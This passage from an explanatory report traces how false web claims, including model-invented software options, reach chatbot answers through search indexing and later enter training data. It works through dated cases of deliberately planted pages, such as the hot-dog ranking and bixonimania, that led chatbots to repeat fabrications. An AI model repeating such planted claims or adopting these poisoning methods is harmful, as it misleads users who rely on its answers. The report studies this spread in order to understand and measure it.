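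Google may use other methods. In *Detecting Near-Duplicates for Web Crawling* (2007), Manku, Jain and Das Sarma described work at Google that used a 64-bit fingerprint for each page. They found that, in a collection of eight billion pages, two pages could reasonably be counted as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed in at most three bits. This method also compares wording rather than claims, so it would be unlikely to match two tutorials that recommend the same invented option in different words.

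This gap matters for the retrieval route because language models reword text easily. When an instance reads the tutorial and writes a help page from it, the help page is normally worded differently, so the search engine keeps both. A later instance may then find what look like two independent sources that agree. In the DeepSeek-R1-8B experiment, rewordings of a single document swayed the model at least as much as separate documents did. By contrast, duplicate removal could reduce a group of direct copies, like the one Eriksen traced, to a few results if the rest of the text on each page was also similar.

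### Which copy survives

When a search engine finds a group of near-duplicates, it chooses one as the canonical page, which represents the group in search results. Google says it picks the page that seems most complete and useful. It considers whether one address redirects to another, which address the sitemap lists, whether a page uses a secure connection, and whether the owner has marked a preferred version in the site's code. Google treats the owner's preference as a hint and may choose a different page. It also crawls the canonical page more often than the others.

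If Google chooses another copy over the company's tutorial, the error usually remains searchable because that copy contains the same false sentence. It may even become searchable sooner. Suppose a large technology site republishes the tutorial word for word on the day it appears, and Google visits that site every hour. Google could index the copy within hours and later file the original as a duplicate. The company's page would then never appear in results, but the invented option would have become searchable days before Googlebot visited the company's blog.

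The choice of canonical page matters more when two near-duplicates disagree. If the agent had copied a 1,000-word page from the Ferrywire manual and added one false twelve-word sentence about `retry_ceiling`, the two pages would share 996 of 1,012 shingles, a similarity of 0.98. A search engine that judged them by wording alone would show one and hide the other. Keeping the manual would remove the false sentence from the results, but keeping the company's page would remove the best evidence that the option doesn't exist. The signals would probably favour the manual, but they measure how established an address is, not whether the disputed sentence is true.

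Peng and Dabek's test of Percolator suggests that duplicate removal takes only seconds. Duplicate removal affects retrieval speed indirectly, by determining whether the tutorial appears under its own address, under somebody else's, or not at all.

### Why an indexed page may not be retrieved

An instance reads far fewer results than an index contains. On Bedrock, a search returns up to 5, 11 or 25 results at the low, medium and high settings respectively, and the default maximum is 11. If the model sends several queries in one search call, they share that limit. OpenAI also offers low, medium and high settings but doesn't tie them to a number of results. If a search returns only 11 results, a tutorial ranked 30th doesn't reach the model, even though it is in the index.

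The limit applies to each search, and a model can search again. AWS says models on Bedrock can reword a query and retry if the first results aren't enough. OpenAI lets developers remove the usual cap on how much search text a long research task can collect, so an agent that works for many minutes may read pages that a quick lookup would miss. The option to search again doesn't help if the first results already seem to answer the question, as they apparently did for GPT-5 in Shah and Ozgur's experiment.

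Search engines don't publish their full ranking formulas, but several known factors put new pages at a disadvantage. Google still counts links, and its original PageRank method gives more weight to a link from a page that has many good links. A new tutorial has few or no links to it. Google says its ranking systems work mainly on individual pages but also use some signals about whole sites, so a post on a well-known site may start with an advantage over one on a small company's blog.

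Clicks also take time to accumulate. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified in the United States government's antitrust case in 2023 that a system called Navboost uses 13 months of data on which results people click. On its first day, the tutorial has no clicks in that data, unlike an old page that many people have chosen for the same query, and it can hardly gain any while it ranks too low for people to see.

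Google's freshness systems, however, favour recent pages when it expects people to want them, such as when they search for an earthquake on the day it happens. An ordinary question about Ferrywire's waiting time would probably not trigger these systems, but it might in the week after a major release, when many people publish and search for instructions, including unchecked ones.

An instance's results may also depend on another company's ranking. Each search engine has its own index and ranking formula, so the tutorial can be fifth in one and fiftieth in another. Engines may also rank model-written text higher, which would shorten the delay for the tutorial.

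### The age of pages that rank

The most widely quoted figures on ranking delays come from companies that sell search-marketing software. *How Long Does It Take to Rank in Google?* (Ahrefs, 2025) found that only 1.74% of new pages reached Google's first ten results for at least one query within a year, down from 5.7% in the 2017 edition. Almost 73% of the pages in the top ten were more than three years old, and the average page in first place was five years old.

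Pages that AI systems cite tend to be somewhat newer than those in ordinary Google results. In *Do AI Assistants Prefer to Cite "Fresh" Content?* (2025), Ahrefs compared the two using about 17 million citations. The cited pages were 1,064 days old on average, 26% less than the 1,432-day average for pages in Google's results, but that is still almost three years.

Ahrefs earns money from people who want their pages to rank higher, and it gains if they believe that ranking is hard and that frequent updates help. Its choice of headline figures therefore deserves some caution. But it has unusually large collections of search data, and researchers outside the search companies have few other sources.

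The ages of pages in the top ten don't measure how long those pages took to get there. If every successful page reached the top ten on its first day and stayed for six years, the pages there would be three years old on average, although none had waited. A high average age mostly reflects successful pages keeping their places, which affects new pages because each has to displace one of them.

The 1.74% is closer to what we need because it tracks new pages over time. It suggests that on typical queries most pages never rank at all, rather than ranking late. As an estimate for the tutorial, it is limited by its sample, which covers pages of every kind, including many that few people would look for. Ahrefs also counts only the queries in its own database, which omits many rare ones. And a page in 15th place counts as a failure, though a model on Bedrock's high setting might read it.

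### Questions that only one page answers

If an instance reads up to *k* results, ranking can exclude a matching page only when more than *k* pages match the query. Otherwise every matching page fits, whatever its links, clicks or age. Three questions to which the tutorial is relevant show how much the number of competing pages can vary.

If a question is about handling slow web servers in general, thousands of good pages compete for 11 places, and the tutorial might never appear. A question about limiting Ferrywire's waiting time has fewer competing pages, perhaps the manual, two forum threads and an old blog post. Those four and the tutorial fit into even the smallest setting on Bedrock, which returns up to five results. For a question about what `retry_ceiling` does in Ferrywire, the tutorial is the only page that contains the name.

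A search engine rarely returns just one result. It also lists pages that match loosely, such as those about retry settings in other libraries, and a strong general page can still rank above an obscure specific one. But a page that uses the exact words of the query and addresses its subject directly has a good chance of ranking high when the other pages do neither. For such a question, the tutorial could rank near the top as soon as it enters the index.

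*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) defines a data void as a search query for which little or no relevant material exists. The paper discusses people who deliberately fill these gaps with propaganda. A name invented by a model creates the same kind of gap without anyone intending harm, because nobody had a reason to publish a page about the name before the model wrote it.

This makes a search a poor check on an invented name. Suppose another instance also invents `retry_ceiling` and searches for the name to check that it exists. Before the tutorial is published, the search finds nothing, which is a useful warning. Afterwards, it finds a page that explains the option and gives sample code. A more careful search for the exact name is more certain to find the tutorial. Different models can make the same mistake, because they sometimes invent the same names.

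Companies encourage models to search on this sort of subject. AWS recommends its search tool for specialised questions that a model knows little about, such as those on "niche APIs" and "specific configuration values". (An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another.) This advice is sensible when the manual is online and complete. But manuals seldom list options that don't exist, so a model may assume the manual left the option out by mistake and trust the tutorial that includes it.

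A lack of competing pages makes the tutorial more likely to be retrieved only once it is in the index. OpenAI warns that its offline search may lack new and rarely accessed pages, and this warning applies most strongly to obscure subjects. An instance that uses such an index could go a long time without retrieving the tutorial because OpenAI hasn't stored it.

### Adding up the delays

For an instance that has to find the tutorial by searching, the average delay to first exposure is the sum of the average delays at each stage:

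*D* = *D*(crawl) + *D*(index) + *D*(cache) + *D*(rank) + *D*(query)

These figures are illustrative. The crawler visits the blog's front page weekly, so it finds the link to the tutorial after 3.5 days on average. Visiting and indexing the tutorial takes another 0.5 days. A search tool that refreshes its saved results once a day adds 0.5 days. If people ask a relevant question twice a day on average, the next one comes 0.5 days later. With no ranking delay, the total is 3.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 days.

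Five days is an average. The first wait alone can last up to a week, so a first exposure after one day or nine would not be unusual.

Changing only the ranking delay gives these totals.

| Ranking delay | Total delay | Share of the total due to ranking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 0% |
| 1 week | 12 days | 58% |
| 30 days | 35 days | 86% |
| 180 days | 185 days | 97% |
| The page never ranks | No exposure by this route | |

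Faster crawling makes much less difference when the ranking delay is long. If the search engine visited the blog every day, the average wait for the crawler would fall from 3.5 days to 0.5. The total would drop from 5 days to 2 with no ranking delay (first row), but only from 185 to 182 with the longest one (fourth row).

The last row can make an average misleading. If the tutorial has a 10% chance of ranking after 30 days and a 90% chance of never ranking, a figure of 35 days describes only one case in ten. For competitive subjects, the chance that a page ever ranks and the delay if it does are more informative than an average.

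The delays also depend on the subject. Questions with the fewest competing pages tend to be ones that people seldom ask. If somebody asks about Ferrywire's waiting time only once every 20 days, the ranking delay may be zero and saved results may hardly matter, but the wait for a query grows from half a day to 20 days, which brings the total to about 24 days. A popular question with a 30-day ranking delay would take about 34.5 days, because somebody asks it almost as soon as the tutorial ranks. The two first exposures come less than two weeks apart, but the popular question can then expose hundreds of instances a day, compared with about 18 a year for the obscure one.

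## How quickly false claims have reached chatbot answers

The five-day estimate for the Ferrywire tutorial depends on invented crawl intervals and query rates. Some real web pages have led chatbots to repeat false claims, and for a few of these claims we know the dates of both the publication and a chatbot's answer. People planted the most precisely dated ones on purpose. Those cases show how fast a false page can reach a chatbot's answer, but not how often a model's own errors do, because a person wrote the false claim.

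### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. The page ranked him first and claimed he had eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. He told Scientific American, in an interview titled *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the site gets little traffic, yet Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. It appeared in Google's Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above Google's ordinary search results, but Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat it.

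One day is short even for a page without competitors. A crawler that visits a site's front page exactly once a week has a one in seven chance of visiting within a day of publication. The chance that two such crawlers, working independently, would both visit within that day is one in 49. So either the crawlers visit Germain's site much more often than weekly, or his publishing software sent them the page's address.

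The other delays hardly applied. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the subject is a flat line, and that one page can easily dominate such a subject. Germain also asked the question himself, so there was no wait for a query. An accidental error on the same subject might have stayed in the index for years before anyone asked.

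Claude's result is hard to interpret. Gizmodo suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page, but Claude may also have answered without searching. Only greater discernment would protect users a month later, and to identify that as the cause we'd need to know whether the page ever entered Claude's context.

Some early answers from other chatbots mentioned that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it wasn't satire, and for a while the answers seemed to treat the ranking more seriously. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes this part of Germain's account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The account gives no times for the edit or the change in the answers.

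It is also unclear when, or whether, chatbots stopped repeating the claim. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists can eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview answered that no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT offered a hypothetical ranking of famous reporters. After more questions, it named Germain but dismissed the claim as not real reporting. But The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported on February 24 that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Both reports may be accurate, since a differently worded question can bring up different pages, and the same question can get different answers.

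Germain had also planted a page about traffic police who excel at Hula-Hooping. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched Google for the subject and got an AI Overview that named two of the officers Germain had invented. By then the BBC had published his article about the hot-dog stunt, but the publicity hadn't stopped Google from repeating claims from the other page.

### An attempt that failed

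Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title. She published an article that put her first, apparently on the basis of a later contest in Paris. The chatbot that answered afterwards still named Germain as champion. (He couldn't remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT.)

Germain's main explanation is that his page was no longer the only one on the subject. The BBC article and a couple of blog posts had repeated his claim, and although the BBC article called it false, it still connected his name with the subject. Notopoulos therefore had to compete with several established pages on a question that had none when Germain began.

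This is a single attempt, and Germain's explanation is a guess. It fits the earlier point that a new page gets into answers fastest when few other pages match the question. If it is right, a debunking can keep a rival falsehood out of answers while helping to keep the original one in circulation.

### A new page in under four hours

The comments under Schneier's post record a shorter interval than Germain's. Schneier published the post at 7:01 a.m. on February 25, 2026. At 10:42 a.m., an anonymous reader posted an answer from xAI's chatbot, Grok, that correctly explained the hoax and listed Schneier's blog among the sites that had covered it.

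If the reader copied the answer faithfully and hadn't mentioned the blog in the question, the new page reached Grok's answer in at most 3 hours and 41 minutes. Schneier's blog is long established and many sites link to it, so crawlers probably return to it often. Grok was repeating something true, but crawling and indexing work the same way for a false page. If a well-known blog published the Ferrywire tutorial, `retry_ceiling` might appear in chatbot answers within hours.

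### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, planted a more serious claim. Her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. The team posted about it on the blogging site Medium on March 16, 2024. A preprint, a paper made public before peer review, followed on April 26. Another preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went up on May 6 under invented names, the first of which translates roughly as "lying loser".

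Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT all treated the invented disease as real in April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, also names the search engine Perplexity and says the first such answers appeared within weeks of the two preprints.

The dates don't quite support that description. The May preprint can't have caused an answer in April. If an April answer drew on the earlier preprint, it appeared within four days of that preprint's release. Otherwise, it must have drawn on the Medium posts and appeared 16 to 45 days after the first one went up. We can't narrow this down without knowing which day in April the answer appeared.

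How soon chatbots mentioned the disease also depended on the question. Some answers came after people asked about bixonimania by name. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes starting from the symptoms instead. The chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the usual causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. There was already a large medical literature on sore eyes, but her false pages were the only source on the invented name.

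On November 27, 2024, seven months after the first preprint, the medical journal *Cureus* published a study that included a reference to bixonimania. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. The editor-in-chief retracted the study 16 months later, on March 30, 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives three irrelevant references as the reason, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the study's authors disagreed with the decision.

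If a chatbot supplied that reference, the claim went from a planted page, through a chatbot's answer, to a new page in seven months. The notice doesn't explain how the reference got in, and people also copy citations to papers they haven't read. Osmanovic Thunström believes the study made chatbots more likely to accept the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal had now mentioned it.

ChatGPT was still giving inconsistent answers about bixonimania in March 2026, almost two years after the first reports. It told the journal *Nature* that the name was probably made up. When asked again a few days later, it treated the disease as real, according to Tangermann. The team's May preprint stayed online for 23 months, until April 10, 2026, three days after *Nature* published its report on the experiment.

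### Errors that began with a model

The fastest model-written case is also the oldest. On March 23, 2023, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had falsely stated that Google had shut down its own chatbot, Bard. Bing cited a news article about a tweet in which a user reported asking Bard when Google would shut it down and being told that this had already happened. Bard's source was a joke on the forum Hacker News. Someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown.

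Google had opened Bard to the public on March 21, so Bard's false answer probably helped cause Bing's within about two days. Unlike most chatbot errors, Bard's was published by a user and covered by a journalist, which gave Bing a prominent and very recent page to find.

Daniel Griffin, a researcher who studies web search, accidentally started a slower case in July 2023. He asked two chatbots to summarise "A Short History of Searching", a nonexistent 1948 paper that he attributed to the mathematician Claude Shannon. Boing Boing (2023) reported that the chatbots invented the paper's contents and that Griffin posted their answers on his blog as an example of what can go wrong.

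On September 29, Griffin wrote on Twitter that his links to the answers seemed to have poisoned Bing. TechSpot's *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* reports that Bard also repeated the false claim, and that neither service disclosed that the text came from a chatbot. Griffin's post was a warning, but the services' answers omitted it. In Liu's experiment, by contrast, recycled articles often kept a false claim in circulation without endorsing it.

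Between 60 and 90 days passed from Griffin's post to his tweet, depending on which day in July he posted. That is an upper limit on how long the false claim took to reach Bing's answers, because he tried the question on a whim and Bing could have been giving the false answer since the summer. The case is also harder to interpret than Germain's, because Griffin's question contained a false premise that had already led two chatbots to invent a summary. Bing might have invented one without his post, but Bing's and Bard's answers followed the material in it, which is evidence against this.

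The package name react-codeshift spread without a search engine. Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, says the name blends those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared in a batch of 47 agent skills that a model had written. An agent skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads into its context before a certain kind of task, so anyone who copies the file passes the error to their own agents.

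Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. By then the 237 repositories included a Japanese translation. He soon saw downloads of his empty package, some of them from agents following the copied instructions. We don't know how long the error took to reach an agent. Even with an exact date for the original files, we couldn't work this out from the downloads, because there was nothing to download before January 14 and agents may have been trying and failing for some time.

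Registering the name react-codeshift kept attackers from using it, but it also removed a sign that the instructions were wrong. An agent that checks npm today may find a package with that name and treat the instructions as valid.

ChatGPT has also cited Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with articles written by Grok. These citations are evidence that one company's model can supply sources for another's. They don't show how quickly errors spread, because a cited article may be correct, and a false sentence may have been added after the launch. To measure the speed, we would need a false sentence in Grokipedia, the date it went up, and a dated chatbot answer that repeats it.

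### Testing whether a claim is in the weights

A false answer looks the same whether the model retrieved the claim or learned it in training, so the easiest way to tell is to compare the date the claim was published with the date the answer appeared. An answer that appears within a day of publication can't come from pretraining, because collecting the page, training a model on it, and releasing that model takes longer than a day. Even a model released that same day was trained on text collected earlier.

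The same reasoning works over longer periods if we know which version gave the answer. If a developer released a version in January and somebody published a false page in June, that version's weights can't contain the page, even if the false answer appears in December. A tester has to record the exact version because a chatbot can switch to a newer one under the same product name.

When the model version is newer than the page, the dates can't show whether the false claim came from search or training, so the tester can repeat the question with search switched off. If the claim disappears, it probably came from retrieved text, and if it remains, the weights are the likely source. Both tests should use the same version and a new conversation without saved notes, because an old conversation can carry the claim over.

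A few tries aren't enough. If the weights produce the claim with probability *p* on each try, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent tries is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a claim appears in 3% of a chatbot's answers, a tester who asks ten times has a 74% chance of never seeing it. Asking a hundred times lowers that chance to about 5%.

Testing a model with search off can also give a false positive. A model that has never seen the word "bixonimania" may still describe a plausible disease when asked about it, just as two chatbots summarised a paper that Shannon never wrote. The question should therefore require a detail that nobody could guess, such as the 7.5 hot dogs or the name of one of Germain's officers. Asking about an invented name that has never been published also helps show how readily the model makes up such answers.

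Some products can't be tested this way. Google writes AI Overviews from search results, so the feature has no version without search. A tester could try a Gemini model through Google's developer service instead, but it might not be the model used for AI Overviews.

For such products, whoever controls the page can change a detail on it. If the answers start giving the new detail while the version stays the same, they depend on the page. The new detail may take time to appear in the answers because some tools keep using a stored copy.

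### The hot-dog page as "poisoned training data"

Many people described Germain's stunt as an attack on training data. Schneier put "training data" in his title and opened by claiming that a website is enough to carry out such an attack. Gizmodo wrote that companies appear to feed scraped web content into their models without vetting it.

The 24-hour interval rules out retraining as the source of the answers Germain saw. Other details also suggest the chatbots retrieved his page. Gizmodo notes that Gemini reproduced his text almost word for word, which is easy with the page in the context and unlikely after training on one obscure page among billions. Germain's added line about satire apparently changed the answers, as an edit to a retrieved page would. When Gizmodo pressed ChatGPT on the subject, the chatbot linked to his page and to later posts about the experiment.

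The description may still become accurate, because developers could have collected the page since February 2026 and could train a future version on it. They would probably also train that version on the BBC article and the other coverage, most of which calls the championship a hoax.

The distinction matters to anyone trying to fix the answer, because Google can stop retrieving a page without changing its model.

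How bixonimania reached the chatbots is less clear. Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose large collection of web pages many developers use for training, though she also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet. Training is unlikely to explain the April 2024 answers, because Google and OpenAI, whose models Microsoft used in Copilot, would each have had to collect the Medium post, train on it and release the updated model within 45 days.

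By March 2026, chatbots could have picked up the false claim through either training or search. Developers had had almost two years to train on the blog posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* study, and all three may also have been available through search. ChatGPT changed its answer within a few days, but this doesn't show which route the claim took, because different search results, a new version or ordinary random variation could each have caused the change. Repeating the question many times with search turned off would have shown whether the claim came from training or search.

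### The intervals, and the cases nobody reports

The table lists the time from publication to a dated answer. Schneier's post is the only true page in it.

| Claim | Written by | Published | Dated answer | Interval | Repeated it | Didn't repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier's post (true) | A person | February 25, 2026, 7:01 | Same day, by 10:42 | At most 3 h 41 min | Grok | Not tested |
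| Hot-dog ranking | A person | February 2026 | Within a day | Under 24 hours | ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews | Claude |
| Notopoulos's rival ranking | A person | After the BBC article | None | No appearance | None known | Google or ChatGPT |
| Bixonimania, from the first Medium post | People | March 16, 2024 | April 2024 | 16 to 45 days | Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT | None named |
| Bard's shutdown | Bard, after a person's joke | Probably March 21, 2023, or later | By March 23, 2023 | Probably two days at most | Bing | Not tested |
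| Shannon's invented paper | Two chatbots | July 2023 | By September 29, 2023 | At most 60 to 90 days | Bing, Bard | None named |
| react-codeshift | A model | Before January 14, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Some coding agents | Unknown |
| Errors in Grokipedia | Grok | October 2025 or later | Unknown | Unknown | ChatGPT has cited the site | Unknown |

The difference between Germain's and Griffin's intervals does not show that human falsehoods spread faster than model errors, because each interval depends on when the person checked. Germain knew what he had planted and began checking at once, so his interval is close to the time the claim actually took to reach chatbot answers. Griffin had no reason to check and found the error by chance. If Germain had waited two months to check, his interval would also have been two months. A search engine also has no obvious reason to index a page sooner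 because a person wrote it.

The table also contains too many successes, because people report a successful stunt more often than a failed one. Suppose 100 people plant a false page and 20 of the claims reach a chatbot within a day. If all 20 people who succeeded publish their results but only four of the 80 who failed do, readers see 20 successes in 24 attempts, a rate of 83% instead of the real 20%. We know about Notopoulos's failure largely because she is a journalist and was challenging a stunt that had just become famous.

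Reported intervals are probably too short for a similar reason. A tester who stops checking after a week will count a page as a failure even if it would have reached an answer in the second month. Long delays therefore tend to go unrecorded unless somebody finds one by accident, as Griffin did.

Some successes are missing too, because a company that profits from a planted claim has no reason to announce when the page went up or how soon it worked. Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist, who told him that companies were already planting such pages. Gizmodo repeats Germain's example of a cannabis gummy brand whose claim to have no side effects appeared in AI answers.

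A better estimate would need a list of test pages fixed in advance, on sites of different sizes and on subjects that many existing pages cover as well as subjects that few or none do. Researchers would ask each chatbot the same questions every day for several months, with search on and off, and publish the result for every page, including those that never appeared in an answer. The test pages could contain harmless invented claims like Germain's, as long as the researchers took the pages down afterwards.

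## How long errors take to enter model weights

In February 2026, Germain's hot-dog page reached ChatGPT's answers within a day. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose training data runs well past February, came out on September 3, more than six months after the page. Most recent models have come out two to five months after their training data ends, and a page published just after that date can only be included in a later model's training data. Fine-tuning can be far quicker. Cursor, which makes programming software, has described updating a deployed model's weights every five hours.

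### From a web page to a snapshot

Developers collect training pages with their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, or take them from Common Crawl, which has released roughly one snapshot a month in 2026. Each snapshot contains the pages from one round of crawling. Common Crawl collected the June pages between June 2 and 18 and released them on June 22 (*June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). It collected the August pages between August 7 and 20 and released them on August 24 (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

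If the company posted the Ferrywire tutorial on August 10 and the crawler reached it on August 15, anyone could download it as part of the snapshot nine days later. If the company posted it on August 21, the tutorial would miss that snapshot and could only appear in a later one. A page that Common Crawl picks up can be available for training within weeks, so most of the delay on this route comes after that.

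Common Crawl may also miss the tutorial. Its August snapshot has 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, an average of about 53 per host, and many sites have far more. About a third of the pages in August, and less than a quarter in June, came from addresses Common Crawl had never visited before.

### Why being in a snapshot isn't enough

Before training on a snapshot, developers filter it, remove duplicates and decide how much of each kind of text to use. A page can drop out at any of these steps.

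Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) described one public version of this process in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of training text. For a smaller collection, they used a classifier to select educational pages and kept 1.3 trillion tokens. A classifier like this rates pages on clear explanations and useful content, so the Ferrywire tutorial might score well despite its invented option.

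Duplicate removal mostly uses the same techniques that search engines use, including MinHash, so it catches direct copies but misses many reworded ones. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each snapshot but not across snapshots, because their models performed better that way. A page that stays online for a year can therefore enter the training set up to twelve times, once for each monthly snapshot.

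Developers also mix the web text with books, code and other sources, and can train the model on some sources several times and on only part of others. A false sentence in a heavily used source therefore appears in training more often than the same sentence on a blog.

As an invented example, suppose the tutorial stays online for a year, Common Crawl captures it in half of the twelve monthly snapshots, and one page in ten passes the filters. The tutorial then appears in the training data 12 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.6 times on average. But a filter usually treats the same page the same way each time, so the tutorial will probably appear either about six times (a 10% chance) or not at all (a 90% chance).

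### Training, testing and release

Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months. DeepSeek, for example, reported that pretraining its V3 model in 2024 took less than two months. Developers then fine-tune and test the model before release.

A developer can add newer text late in a training run, or continue pretraining an existing model on recent pages. Either practice could explain why some models come out only about two months after their data ends.

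Testing is unlikely to catch an obscure error. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects without search. The model gave more right answers than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, and slightly more wrong ones. Such a test measures how often a model gets facts wrong in general, but it would catch `retry_ceiling` only if it included a question about Ferrywire.

A known tendency to invent facts also doesn't always stop a release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had used its tests for hallucination (false statements that a model makes up) more to track overall progress than to block launches. It said it would start treating hallucination as a possible reason to hold a model back.

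### Cutoffs and release dates

The lag is the time between the end of a model's training data and the model's release. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026, and its training data runs to June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. The lag was between two and three months, depending on when in June the data ends. The table gives the shortest lag the dates allow, rounded to whole months.

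The other cutoffs also come from documents published by the developers, including Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Gemini release dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists technical summaries with the date the company published or last updated each one. If a date reflects a later update, it could make a Gemini model's lag look longer than it was.

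| Model | Developer | Data runs to | Released | Shortest lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | January 2025 | November 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | January 2025 | February 2026 | 13 months |
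| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google DeepMind | March 2026 | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | March 2026 | August 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months |
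| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |

The median lag is four months. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the two longest lags. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for the Gemini 3 family as a whole, so it may not apply to every part of the models' data.

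### Frequent releases with old data

Release dates alone can understate how long an error takes to enter model weights, because a developer can release models often without adding newer pages to the training data. Google's model cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026, about three weeks apart, but all three models have a March 2026 cutoff. If somebody had published the Ferrywire tutorial in April, none of these models would have learned its error from pretraining data.

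Anthropic's cutoffs also move in steps. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 all have data up to January 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for four later models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a cutoff of February 16, 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's is April 30, about ten weeks later.

How long a page waits therefore depends on two things: the time until the next cutoff, and the lag between that cutoff and release. If cutoffs are *C* months apart and the lag is always *L* months, a page waits between *L* and *L* + *C* months, and pages published at random times wait

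*L* + *C*/2

months on average. The interval between releases doesn't appear in the formula, because a release with the same data as the last one doesn't help a new page.

Claude Opus 5, for example, was the first Claude model in the table with data from after January 2026. For a tutorial published on February 1, the wait until the model's release in late July would have been almost six months. For one published at the end of May, it would have been less than two. With *C* = 4 and *L* = 2, the average wait is four months.

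These waits end with the first model that could contain the error, but its training data may omit the page, or the model may learn nothing from the page. Different developers' training data will also reach the same page at different times. A tutorial from September 2025 is too new to be in Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data, but Claude Fable 5 could have trained on it, although the two models were released only four months apart.

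### Effective cutoffs

A single cutoff date can hide large differences between subjects. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular source matches. They estimated it by testing a model on dated versions of the same documents, such as monthly versions of a Wikipedia article. The version that the model predicts best indicates how recent its knowledge of that source is. The method doesn't require access to the training data.

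Effective cutoffs were often very different from the ones developers reported. Cheng and colleagues traced this partly to old material in new Common Crawl snapshots, which is consistent with the large share of repeat visits in 2026. Duplicate removal also contributed, because it can leave several slightly different versions of a document in the training set. If the agent had added `retry_ceiling` to an old page instead of writing a new one, earlier versions without the false option could outnumber the version with it.

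Google now reports such a difference itself. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives the same dates. The lag for Gemini 3.8 Flash is about five months in some domains but may be 19 in others. Google doesn't list the domains, so we can't tell which figure applies to a minor software library.

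Stated and measured dates can also agree. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models about events from different periods. Grok 4's answers stayed accurate for events from the start of 2021 through late 2024. Accuracy then fell and refusals rose sharply, which suggests that the model's training data ends at about the point where it starts declining questions. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, more than half a year after that point.

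In this kind of test, a model can do badly on recent events even though its training data contains some pages about them. People keep writing about an event for years, so the last few months before a cutoff have fewer pages about them than they eventually will. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5's most reliable knowledge ends six months before its training data does. An error published in those six months could have been in the data and still have had little effect.

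### How repetition affects what a model learns

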